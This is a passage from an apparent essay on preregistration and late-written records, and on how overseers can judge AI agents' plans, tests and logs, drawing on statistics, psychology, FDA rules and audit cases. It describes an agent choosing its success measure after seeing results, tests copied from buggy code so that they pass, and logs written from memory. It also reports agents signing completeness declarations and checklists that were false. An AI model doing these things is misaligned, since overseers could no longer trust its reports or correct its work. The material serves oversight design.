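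A search through many correlations fails the same standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Mayo's example of a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo applies different definitions of severity to harmless and harmful cases, and Mayo replied that both definitions express the same idea.

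The deeper disagreement is about whether the strength of evidence depends on results that a procedure could have produced but didn't. Many Bayesians, who use evidence to revise the probability of a hypothesis, say it doesn't. They accept the likelihood principle, which holds that data support one hypothesis over another only through how probable each makes the data. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, points out that under this principle it doesn't matter when someone thought of a hypothesis. She objects that a researcher who is free to construct a rival hypothesis after seeing the data has a good chance of finding one that fits better, even when the original is true.

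A Bayesian overseer can still distrust the 10:40 plan, for Keynes's reason. If each useful change improves exactly one of ten measures, and nobody has a reason to expect one more than another, the 10% chance that caching helps divides into 1% for each measure. A positive result on the slowest requests then raises the chance that caching improves them from 1% to only about 14%. The overseer would start higher than 1% if an engineer had explained beforehand why caching should help slow requests in particular, and the late plan suggests that such a reason existed beforehand.

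The reader also loses evidence about the agent. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person predicts all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Only the second person's record is a reason to trust the prediction for the hundredth toss, because 99 correct predictions are very unlikely to be luck but could come from a reliable method. Likewise, a correct plan written at 9:50 is some evidence that the agent understands the service, while one written at 10:40 shows only that the agent can read the results.

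*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén 2025) defends one advantage of accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to data already collected. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the reason, which is that such data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated. An agent that commits itself at 9:50 to the prediction that slow requests will get faster has a motive to adjust the test until it shows that. If the agent writes its criterion afterwards, it can fit the criterion to the measurements without changing them.

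### Rubin's defence of HARKing

Mark Rubin, a psychologist, argues that readers can evaluate many HARKed hypotheses fairly even if they are wrong about when the researcher thought of them. He imagines an experiment in which some students eat an apple every day for a week and others eat none. The researcher measures various outcomes and finds that the apple eaters' mood improved. The researcher then searches the literature and finds a theory that vitamin C improves mood and evidence that apples are rich in it. The paper presents the hypothesis that eating apples improves mood as though it had come first.

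Readers of the paper are wrong about whether the hypothesis or the result came first, but they can still judge the vitamin C argument without the new result, then use the result to raise or lower their estimate. Rubin calls this post hoc prediction and distinguishes it from accommodation, in which the result is the only basis for the hypothesis. On this view, the date of a hypothesis is usually uninformative.

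Kerr had already considered a version of this argument and doubted that people who know a result can reconstruct what they would have believed without knowing it. Rubin replies that hindsight may distort private beliefs, but anyone can inspect the reasons given in a published paper.

The apple example has a further weakness, because the researcher measured several outcomes and chose a hypothesis to suit the one that changed. With enough outcomes, one would probably have changed by chance, and the literature might well have supplied a theory for it. Rubin answers that readers can recognise a poor theory, and that hiding the number of tests is a separate fault from hiding when the hypothesis arose. A researcher could hide the timing but still disclose every test and adjust the significance threshold.

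Rubin also argues that some multiple tests need no adjustment. For example, a study of how gender, age and social class relate to mathematics scores tests three separate claims, and a false positive on one does not affect the others. Adjustment is appropriate when success on any one of several tests would confirm the same claim. The caching test meets this condition because the agent would have accepted an improvement on any of the five measures as proof that the change worked, so by Rubin's standard the overseer needs to know about all five.

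Rubin's defence relies on editors, expert reviewers and open data to expose weak reasoning and missing tests. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues showed that an agent's plan may get much less scrutiny. A language model can also write a plausible technical reason for any of the five measures in seconds, so a good rationale is probably weaker evidence in an agent's plan than in a scientific paper.

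One piece of Rubin's evidence counts against his conclusion. To test Kerr's claim that HARKing encourages other fudging, he reanalysed a survey of 217 German psychology researchers. On average, those who admitted to reporting unexpected findings as predicted were hardly more likely to admit to other questionable practices (a correlation of 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But they were more likely to admit to leaving out some of a study's measures (0.35), reporting only studies that "worked" (0.28) and excluding data after seeing the effect on the results (0.26). Rubin notes that all three can be legitimate. But they can also hide alternatives from a reader, which is why a late plan is dangerous. The survey relies on self-reports, and it covers psychologists rather than AI agents.

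In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus (2013) discuss a scientist who already has her data and pretends she predicted it. Most people feel that this lie undermines her results. A natural explanation is that she claims more support for her theory than she has. That explanation works only if a theory gains more support from predicting data than from accommodating data already known. Rubin would have to say that the lie doesn't weaken the evidence as long as her theory has independent grounds.

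Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, answers the general view that there is no logical reason to treat early and late hypotheses differently. That view, she argues, fits only accounts of evidence that ignore how often a procedure leads to error. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, partly agrees. He accepts that preregistration, which means depositing a dated plan before the results are known, may help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense. It does not help, he argues, with severity as the philosopher Karl Popper measured it:

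p(e, hb) / p(e, b)

This ratio compares the probability of the evidence e given the hypothesis h and background knowledge b with its probability given b alone. Neither term depends on when anyone wrote the hypothesis. For the caching decision, Mayo's measure is more useful, because the overseer needs to know how often this way of working would get a useless change approved.

### Tests written from finished code

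When an agent writes a software test after the code, it may take the expected result from the code that the test is supposed to check. Suppose the company wants cached answers to expire after 60 seconds, but the agent confuses its units and the code keeps them for 60 minutes. If the agent writes the test by reading the code, the test may check that an answer is still in the cache after 59 minutes. That test would pass while users keep getting stale answers, whereas a test written from the company's requirement would have failed.

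This can happen even if the agent never searched through any results. One test copied from one faulty line is enough, so the calculation for plans doesn't apply. The test is still useful for catching accidental changes to the expiry time later, but it is no evidence that the original expiry time was right.

Writing the test first makes this kind of copying impossible, although an agent that misread the requirement could still make the same mistake in both the test and the code. A late test can also be sound if the agent derives the expected answer from the requirement. The overseer can check that answer against the requirement, or deliberately break the code and see whether the test fails. Readers can therefore make up for much of what is lost when a test is written late, as long as somebody wrote down the requirement independently of the code.

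### Logs written from memory

A log is useful mainly as a second account of the work. If the agent's summary reports a thirty-minute test and a log written during the run shows ten minutes, the overseer has found an error. If the agent writes the log at the end, it bases both documents on the same memory or condensed version of the session, so both will probably give thirty minutes.

Suppose an agent's summary is wrong about one detail in ten, and a log kept during the run is also wrong about one in ten, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong about the same detail only one time in a hundred. If the agent instead writes the log afterward from the same memory as the summary, both will be wrong about the same one detail in ten. The two records will agree even where they are wrong, so the log gives the overseer no evidence beyond the summary.

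These figures are invented, since nobody appears to have measured the errors in logs that agents write late. If late logs make the work look closer to the plan than it was, as closing reports tended to in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample, they will also seem to confirm that the agent did as it was told.

An overseer can replace a doubtful test with a new one, but can't find out what happened in an old run by doing a new run. To check a log written after the work, the overseer needs some record made during the run, such as the harness's record of tool calls.

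### When the order makes no difference

The validity of a formal proof doesn't depend on when it was written. A mathematician, or a program that checks each step, can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, however many failed attempts came before. The reader must still check that the theorem is the one the task called for, because an agent that could not prove it might have proved an easier one, but reading the theorem's statement is enough to check this.

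Some conclusions drawn from data are almost as safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Mayo's example of a class's average test score. Someone who calculates the average builds the claim entirely from the scores, but the claim could not fit those scores if it were false. Mayo makes a similar case for finding a suspect by searching a DNA database when false matches are extremely rare. But the error rate must be low enough for the number of comparisons. If a false match occurs once in a million comparisons, a search of a million innocent people has about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

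For the caching change, the simplest remedy is to run the test again on new traffic, with the slowest requests as the only measure. The plan from 10:40 would then come before the new result. In the worst case above, the agent picked its measure from ten, and only 22% of such successes are real. A second success raises that figure to about 82%, provided the measure it picked is the one that a useful change improves and the new test has the same 80% power and 5% false-positive rate. The figure for a single test with a fixed plan is 64%.

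The new test must use new data, because repeating the analysis on the measurements from 10:00 would produce the same winner. Sometimes no new data are available, for example because the test measured traffic during a one-day sale. The overseer then has to find out how the agent chose its measure, either from reliable evidence that the plan came first or from a complete list of what the agent tried.

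## What has preregistration shown about committing to a plan in advance?

Scientists usually show that a plan came before the results by preregistering it in a dated registry. Medical researchers have registered trials on a large scale since about 2000. Psychologists and economists took up the practice in the 2010s.

Nearly all the evidence on how well preregistration works concerns human researchers. Most of it compares registered studies with unregistered ones rather than early plans with late ones. But some of it covers plans that researchers filed after the work had begun or even finished, which are the closest human equivalent of a backfilled record.

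### What a registry entry shows

*Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how to preregister a study. The researcher fills in a form on a site such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, giving the hypotheses, measures, planned sample and statistical tests. The site stores the answers with a date and time, after which the researcher can't delete them. The entry can stay private for up to four years on OSF and indefinitely on AsPredicted. If the plan changes, the researcher should explain the change in the paper reporting the study, which links to the entry.

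The link to a preregistration shows that the plan existed by the date it was registered. But nobody at the registry checks whether the researcher already had the data, or whether the plan is detailed enough to rule anything out. Few if any journals require reviewers to compare the plan with the paper, even when the paper has a preregistration badge.

A Registered Report goes further, because a journal reviews the plan before the study begins. The researchers submit their introduction and methods, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the final paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They may make only minor changes to it, with the editor's approval, and they can't use analyses they add later to support the main conclusions.

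Registered Reports can require large samples. *Cortex*, the journal that introduced the format in 2013, requires them to have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect under a stricter significance threshold than usual. Binney and colleagues found that only one of the 62 Registered Reports that *Cortex* accepted from 2018 to 2022 studied people with a neuropsychological condition, who are hard to recruit. Nearly half of the journal's ordinary papers in 2022 studied people with such conditions.

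Even a Registered Report may require readers to trust the researchers about the order of events. One review platform grades studies on six levels according to how much the researchers could have known. At level 6 the data don't exist yet, and at level 5 they exist but somebody else controls access. At level 4 the researchers could have obtained the data but certify that they haven't. At level 3 they have the data but certify that they haven't looked. At level 2 they have seen some of the data, and at level 1 they have seen the key variables but say they haven't run the planned analyses. Below level 5, readers must take the researchers' word about what they have seen and done. An agent that can run its test at any moment offers no more assurance than level 4, unless somebody withholds the test data.

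### Do registered studies report fewer successes?

If researchers often choose their main outcome after seeing the results, registration should reduce the number of successes they report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

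Registration required the researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found significant benefits on some other cardiovascular measure, so almost half might have reported a success if the researchers could have chosen the main outcome at the end. The agent in the caching example had that freedom when it chose among five measures.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed, so they could discount the explanation that later trials compared new treatments with effective drugs instead. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The Institute had also become more involved in running trials, and journals had tightened their reporting standards.

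The study also counted a trial as preregistered if its entry came before publication, even if the results were already known. In its list of trials, 18 of the 25 later ones first received funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. Two of those were published in 2000, after six or seven years of work. The researchers may well have fixed their outcomes much earlier in internal protocols, but that can't be confirmed from the registry entries.

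Registered Reports make it more certain that the plan came before the results. In 2021 the psychologists Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. According to Binney and colleagues, the results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may reflect the choice of topic, since 41 of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, often ones that people had reason to doubt. But only half of the other 30, which were new studies, supported their hypothesis.

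Early planning alone can't explain the gap. Journals tend to prefer positive results in ordinary papers (publication bias), and a Registered Report removes that preference as well as fixing the plan. Simple preregistration leaves the preference in place, and the evidence for simple preregistration is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier comparisons that mixed Registered Reports with simple preregistrations. In the first, 64% of preregistered publications reported positive results, against 79% of those without preregistration. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. The paper also compares 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that had no preregistration, and reports no clear difference in the share of positive results or the size of effects. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and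 more often explained how the researchers had chosen the sample size.

### Registration without a plan

The results may be mixed partly because many registrations commit the researcher to very little. Economics is a useful place to test this because its main registry does not require a detailed analysis plan. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 papers as preregistered, of which 44 had a detailed plan and 39 did not.

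Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Published results pile up just above the threshold for significance when researchers do this, or when journals reject results that narrowly miss. The team found a small pile-up of this kind, and registration alone made no detectable difference to it. Studies registered with a detailed plan had less of a pile-up around the usual 5% threshold.

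This is an association, and researchers who write detailed plans may be more careful in other ways. The method also can't distinguish p-hacking from publication bias, and it misses manipulation that pushes a result far past the threshold. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, since people who had to file a plan might file a poor one. Brodeur and colleagues wrote the plan for their own study after collecting the test results but, they say, before analysing them. They can't prove this, so they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory.

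### Late plans and ignored plans

The simplest way to get around a registry is to register late. Many of the older heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied now have entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, but the people who ran the trials added those entries after publishing the results. A reader who saw only the registration number could easily mistake such a trial for a preregistered one.

A study described as "preregistered" may have been registered after it began. Brodeur and colleagues used the term for any trial registered before it ended. When they required registration before the trial began, the number of preregistered papers fell from 83 to 29. The American Economic Association's journals have required registration of field experiments since January 2018, yet only 35% of the test results from those journals came from papers that met even the looser definition. Some of the papers may predate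 the rule. But the rule required a registration number, which a researcher can get at any time. A harness that checks only whether a plan file exists would likewise accept a plan written after the work began.

In 2018 the psychologist Yuki Yamada described a deliberate version, in which a researcher runs the experiment, writes a plan to match the results, registers it and pretends to collect the data. Yamada called this PARKing, for "preregistering after the results are known". The registry's date would be correct, and the plan would match the paper. Nobody knows how common this is, because a successful case looks the same as a properly preregistered study.

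Much more is known about researchers who register on time and then depart from the plan. Claesen and colleagues examined 27 studies published with a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. The changes mostly concerned sample size, rules for excluding participants and statistical analysis. A later comparison of 459 psychology preregistrations with the published papers, also led by van den Akker, found that 52% of the studies left out at least one registered hypothesis and 57% added one. The added hypotheses were not clearly more likely to have significant results, so many of these changes may have been innocent, but a reader who didn't open the registry would still be wrong about what the researchers had planned.

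Medicine has the same problem, despite its longer experience with preregistration. For the COMPare project, a team led by Ben Goldacre, a doctor at the University of Oxford, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing the outcomes in each paper with those the researchers had specified beforehand. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five undeclared outcomes. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, typically after about three months. The plans were already public, but neither the reviewers nor the editors had made sure that the papers matched them.

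### A retracted paper about good practice

The best-known failure of this kind involved some of preregistration's leading advocates. In November 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on whether careful methods make new findings replicable, meaning that other researchers get the same result when they repeat the study. The team included Brian Nosek, who directs the organisation that runs OSF, and Leif Nelson, who co-founded AsPredicted.

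Four laboratories each contributed four new findings from experiments in social and behavioural science. Each laboratory confirmed its own findings with a large sample, and then all four tried to replicate them. The replications gave a significant result in the expected direction 86% of the time, compared with about half in earlier large replication projects. When one laboratory repeated another's experiment, the effect was on average 97% as large as the original. In the paper, the team credited these results to practices such as large samples and preregistration, and stated that it had preregistered all the analyses, both for the individual experiments and for the project as a whole.

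Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, two researchers outside the team, compared this statement with the project's records on OSF. The team had originally planned to test for the "decline effect", the tendency of some effects to shrink over successive replications, and found no such decline. Bak-Coleman and Devezer could find no preregistration of the measures and analyses behind the paper's main claim, the high rate of replication.

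The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after a further review of the team's materials. Its editors cited the false statement about preregistration. They also concluded that the team had misstated the project's original hypotheses, chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported the data and analyses incompletely. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the false statement but rejected the other criticisms. The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript.

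The 86% may be an accurate count of the replications. The retraction concerned the claim about when the team made its plan, because readers had believed that the team chose this measure of success in advance. A different measure might have given a lower figure. The paper also had no comparison group of findings produced with ordinary methods, so it couldn't have shown that the careful methods caused the high rate, regardless of when the team wrote its plan.

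The case is evidence both for and against registries. The team's expertise and the journal's peer review did not prevent a false statement about what the team had planned. But two outsiders could find the mismatch because the records were dated and public.

### When an experiment costs a dollar

Researchers now run behavioural experiments on AI models, such as having them play economic games or make moral choices. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers can especially easily register a plan for these experiments after seeing the results. An experiment with human participants takes weeks and costs money, which limits how many versions a researcher can try, whereas a new version of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. The researcher can try many models, prompts and scoring rules, keep the combination that works and then register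 it as the plan.

To show how much this freedom matters, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned earlier. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, some versions gave negative scores and others scores above 1. A researcher could have picked versions showing that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse.

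The economist John Horton and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from low costs. They doubt that preregistration has much benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment", because anyone who distrusts a result can run more versions. Vaccaro replies that reviewers seldom do so, and that publishing the code for the final version doesn't show the versions the researcher abandoned. Horton's argument is stronger for an overseer who can order a rerun automatically, but that overseer still has to know which measure to test.

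Vaccaro proposes a registration form that asks for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and the rules for handling refusals and unusable answers. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie on the form, but expects the risk to their reputation to discourage them. That is less reassuring when an agent fills in the form, because in Greenblatt's experience agents sometimes signed a required declaration of completeness that was false.

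In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose preregistering tests of AI systems too, including those that companies run on their own models. Leading developers say little in the reports they publish with new models about why they chose particular benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left out the results. Under the protocol, evaluators would register their plan before testing and then document each departure from it.

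In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that "AI scientists", agents that do research themselves, should have to enter each hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before starting any simulation or laboratory test. Human researchers find registration laborious, but software could do it with a single automatic request. The repository would also preserve the failures that scientists rarely publish, and developers could train later systems on them.

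Bisht and colleagues think automatic registration would leave deliberate misconduct as the only way around the rule, but an agent that has to send the request itself may send it late or forget it, as agents do with other required steps. The harness could refuse to start an experiment until the repository confirms the entry, but the agent might already have run an informal trial elsewhere. Nobody appears to have tested the proposal.

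Some AI researchers already use software to enforce their plans. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the program that ran the experiments would not start unless the protocol file exactly matched the saved version, and the researchers recorded departures from the protocol in a file they could only add to. In two of the studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the software kept the test data locked until the researchers had saved the preregistration. The paper also labels every result as planned or chosen afterwards.

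These controls help researchers keep to their own plans, but they are weaker evidence for outsiders because the researchers also control the software. Disclosing what the researchers knew when they wrote a plan can also help. The third study in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) was preregistered, but the researchers state in the paper that they wrote the preregistration knowing the results of the first two studies, and so knew the direction of the pattern. Like the label on a late entry, this disclosure helps readers judge how much weight to give the plan's date.

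### Waiting for a model that does not exist yet

A stronger approach is to choose a test that nobody could have run when the plan was registered. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) did this with its seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. The study registered its protocol on OSF and then took its seeds from a number that a public service issued after the registration. The service issues unpredictable numbers every 30 seconds, so nobody could have tried out the seeds beforehand.

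Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, apply preregistration to studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of documents. The researcher develops the procedure on existing models, then registers it with a precise rule for which future models will qualify. The researcher then runs the test that counts on the first qualifying model released after registration. A prompt tuned to push one model towards the desired answer often won't have the same effect on the next.

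Thomas and colleagues tried this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The researchers assumed that none were, because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers ran 11 versions of the procedure, with different prompts and settings, on models from four companies. They counted a false finding, or "hack", when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

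On the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) disappeared when the researchers applied the same version to the next model. On the diet task, 32 of 44 (72.7%) did. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Seven versions had produced a hack on the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok.

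The preceding model was GPT 5.4, which the registration had not listed among the models already tested, as the paper discloses in a footnote. The published results show that if the comparison starts instead from GPT 5.3, the last model released before GPT 5.4, all five of its hacks fail on Grok, so the departure from the registration didn't make the result look better.

The diet figure needs a more cautious reading. On that task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and version (24%) counted as hacks. A version that had just produced a hack did so again on the next model 27% of the time, barely above the overall rate. Most of these hacks therefore look like chance results, which the protocol blocked as any fresh test would. On the review task, a version that had produced a hack once did so again 26% of the time, against an average of 12%, which suggests that some versions had a lasting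 bias. Testing on a new model gives less protection against a bias that many models share.

The protocol held up fairly well when Thomas and colleagues considered a more strategic researcher. Even if the researcher registered the version with the strongest false result, or the one that had worked on the most models so far, testing on the next model still blocked at least 60% of hacks. When they added real differences to the diet data, testing on the next model confirmed them about as often as repeating the test on the same model. The median wait between a random registration date and the next model release was only about ten days. However, the evaluation covered only two simple classification tasks. A researcher could also register many versions privately and reveal only the one that succeeded. AsPredicted blocks near-identical entries and OSF eventually makes entries public, which makes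 this harder but still possible.

### What an agent's plan would need

No study has tested whether preregistration makes agents' reports more reliable, but the evidence from human researchers suggests that a plan needs detail to make a difference. In the caching example, an agent that registered only "Test whether caching improves performance" at 9:50 could still have chosen among all five measures at 10:40. Such a registration would resemble the ones economists filed without a detailed plan, which had no visible effect. A useful plan would specify the measure (the response time of the slowest requests), how large an improvement would count as success, how long the test would run, and which requests the agent may exclude.

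Someone other than the agent has to supply the date, and the overseer also needs some assurance that the agent had not already run the test. The overseer could get that assurance by accepting only results from traffic that arrives after the registration. New traffic serves the same purpose for the caching test as the next model does for Thomas and colleagues, but the wait is minutes instead of days.

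Somebody must then compare the plan with the report. Human preregistration has failed most often at this step, because the comparison is tedious and nobody has the job of doing it. An overseer of agents could have software compare each registered plan with the harness's record of the tests that ran. The comparison should include plans that the agent registered and abandoned, since an agent can write fifty plans as easily as one. An agent may have good reasons to change its plan, so the overseer should ask about a mismatch before rejecting the report.

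Positive results dropped sharply in Registered Reports partly because journals had promised to publish failures. If an overseer approves only tests that pass, or a training process rewards only those, an agent that registers a precise plan takes a risk that an agent with a vague plan avoids. Compulsory registration could then produce many plans that are filed on time but rule out almost nothing. To prevent this, overseers would have to accept a well-run test as completed work even when it fails.

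## What have auditors and regulators learned from records written late?

Scientists can usually skip preregistration without breaking the law, but drug manufacturers and the auditors of listed companies are legally required to keep records of how they did their work. Inspectors rely on those records because they can't watch the work. Regulators therefore had to decide how to treat records written late long before AI agents existed.

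All the evidence here is about people. The cases of the accounting firm KPMG and backdated stock options involve records written late. In the nuclear case, workers logged inspections they hadn't made, so those records were invented rather than late.

### Drug factories and the scrap of paper

Since 1978, drug manufacturers in the United States have had to record their work as they do it. Section 211.100(b) of the federal regulations requires them to follow written production procedures, document each one "at the time of performance", and record and justify any departure.

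The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects the factories, expects their records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). Its guidance on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), links each criterion to particular regulations. A record is attributable if a reader can tell who did the work, and contemporaneous if that person made the record during the work. It is original if it is the first recording or a true copy. Accuracy corresponds to the content claim, and contemporaneity to the order claim. ALCOA has no letter for completeness, but the FDA includes it in its definition of data integrity.

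The FDA applies these criteria strictly. Suppose a technician weighs an ingredient at 10:00, writes the weight on a scrap of paper, copies it into the laboratory notebook at 10:40 and throws the scrap away. The FDA does not accept this, even if the technician copied the weight correctly. The notebook entry is neither contemporaneous nor original, and nobody can check it against the scrap.

Electronic records must meet the same standard. The FDA says laboratories that use chromatography, which separates a sample into its ingredients, should save the data after each sample goes through the instrument instead of once at the end of the series. They should also keep a record of the runs they abandoned. An agent that writes its whole log after finishing the job records its work later than the FDA says a laboratory should.

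The FDA recommends controlling blank forms, either by using bound notebooks with numbered pages or by numbering loose forms and counting them when they are returned. It also recommends keeping spoiled forms on file with a written reason for replacing them. Under these controls, a worker who rewrites a bad page has to explain a gap in the numbers, but an agent can rewrite its plan any number of times without leaving any sign of it, unless the harness keeps every version.

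The agent in the caching example did something close to what the FDA calls "testing into compliance", which means testing different samples until one passes. The FDA prohibits this, and it has criticised laboratories in warning letters for using real samples in what the laboratories called trial runs. A laboratory that has sound scientific reasons to reject a result must still keep it in the batch record, with the investigation that justified rejecting it. Under such a rule, the agent's folder would have had to include the four measures that hardly moved as well as the one that improved.

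For electronic records, the eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires an audit trail, a log in which the computer automatically records when anyone creates, changes or deletes an entry. Changes must not obscure the earlier version. Where appropriate, the system must also enforce the order of steps, for example by refusing to accept a step until the previous one is complete. The FDA adds that the system's administrator should be independent of the people responsible for the records' content. A coding agent that can edit the folder holding its own log does not meet that standard.

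The audit-trail rule took effect in 1997, and companies soon complained about the cost. The FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) announced that the agency did not intend to enforce the rule's specific audit-trail requirements while it re-examined them. The FDA continued to enforce the older requirements to document dates, times and the sequence of events, as well as the rule about the order of steps. Its 2018 guidance still described the re-examination as pending.

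### A date, a name and a reason

An auditor checks a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. Investors see the opinion but not the work behind it, so the auditor keeps a file of working papers for reviewers and inspectors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States, and its standard for these files is *AS 1215*.

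The audit file must show that the auditors did the work, who did it and when they finished, in enough detail for an experienced outside auditor to follow. The auditors must complete all necessary procedures before they release their report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file, which they must keep for seven years. After the 14 days, they may add documents but not delete any. Each addition must show the date, who prepared it and why it was added. An honest late entry from an agent would include the same details.

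The PCAOB explained its reasoning in an appendix to *AS 1215* (2004). It expected papers added well after an audit to be worse than those written during the work, because memories fade and the staff who attended a meeting may have left. An agent can lose the equivalent information within an hour, when the harness condenses or closes the session.

Auditors used to have 45 days to assemble their final documentation. The PCAOB shortened that deadline, starting with fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, for the largest audit firms and a year later for the others (Federal Register, 2024). Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that electronic files take less time to assemble and that a shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter them improperly.

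The board also proposed a rule, borrowed from Californian law, that inspectors should presume auditors hadn't done any work they hadn't documented, unless the auditors could show otherwise. Commenters worried about the effect on lawsuits, and the board dropped the presumption. But if it appears after the deadline that auditors may have skipped a procedure, they must still have "persuasive other evidence" that they did enough work. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but isn't enough on its own.

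An overseer could apply the same test to an agent. If the agent writes in its closing message that it had the pass criterion in mind all along, that is equivalent to an oral explanation. A harness record showing that the agent created the plan file at 9:50 would be persuasive other evidence. The board also believes that auditors should generally not use a signed-off checklist as the only proof that they carried out the steps. Greenblatt's agents signed off an exit checklist they had not completed, which supports that policy.

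The audit rules are more lenient than the drug rules about how records are handled before the report comes out. Auditors may generally discard superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking, but they must keep significant information that contradicts their conclusions. They must label additions to the file only if they make them after the report's release, so a plan written after the tests but before the release could be added without that label.

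### New documents for old audits

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, inspects audits partly by reading their files. *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) describes FRC inspections of two KPMG audits, one of Regenersis's accounts for the year to June 2014 and the other of the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a construction company that later collapsed.

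During the Carillion inspection, members of the audit team created minutes of meetings from the audit and a spreadsheet about how they had selected construction contracts for testing. The meetings were with overseas auditors who had worked on parts of the group, and the audit had taken place several months earlier, according to QEB Hollis Whiteman's *The Executive Counsel to the FRC v KPMG*, an account by the chambers of two of the FRC's barristers. During the Regenersis inspection, auditors created a paper on goodwill, the amount a company pays for a business above the value of its identifiable assets.

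The auditors presented these documents as work from the original audits. They claimed that the papers had been missing from the files only by mistake, according to *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG* (Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham, 2023). City AM's *Junior KPMG auditor 'should have questioned' manager's instructions, tribunal says* reports that a manager told a junior accountant to copy the minutes into an old document. The tribunal could see no reason for this except to pass the minutes off as notes from the time.

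The misconduct over the minutes was the false account of when and how the team had created them. The FRC did not accuse KPMG of carrying out either audit badly, and the tribunal found a separate allegation about the content of the minutes not proved. The minutes are therefore unusually clear evidence that a record can mislead an inspector solely through a false claim about when it was written relative to the work. The goodwill paper and the spreadsheet also falsely stated that auditors had performed certain work.

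The tribunal fined KPMG £20 million, reduced to £14.4 million because it had reported itself, cooperated and admitted responsibility. KPMG also agreed to pay £3.95 million towards the costs of the investigation, plus the tribunal's costs. The former partner was fined £250,000 and excluded from the accountants' professional body for ten years. Three more senior employees received fines of £30,000 to £45,000 and exclusions of seven or eight years. The junior accountant received a severe reprimand. Another auditor had settled before the hearing and received a £150,000 fine and a three-year exclusion.

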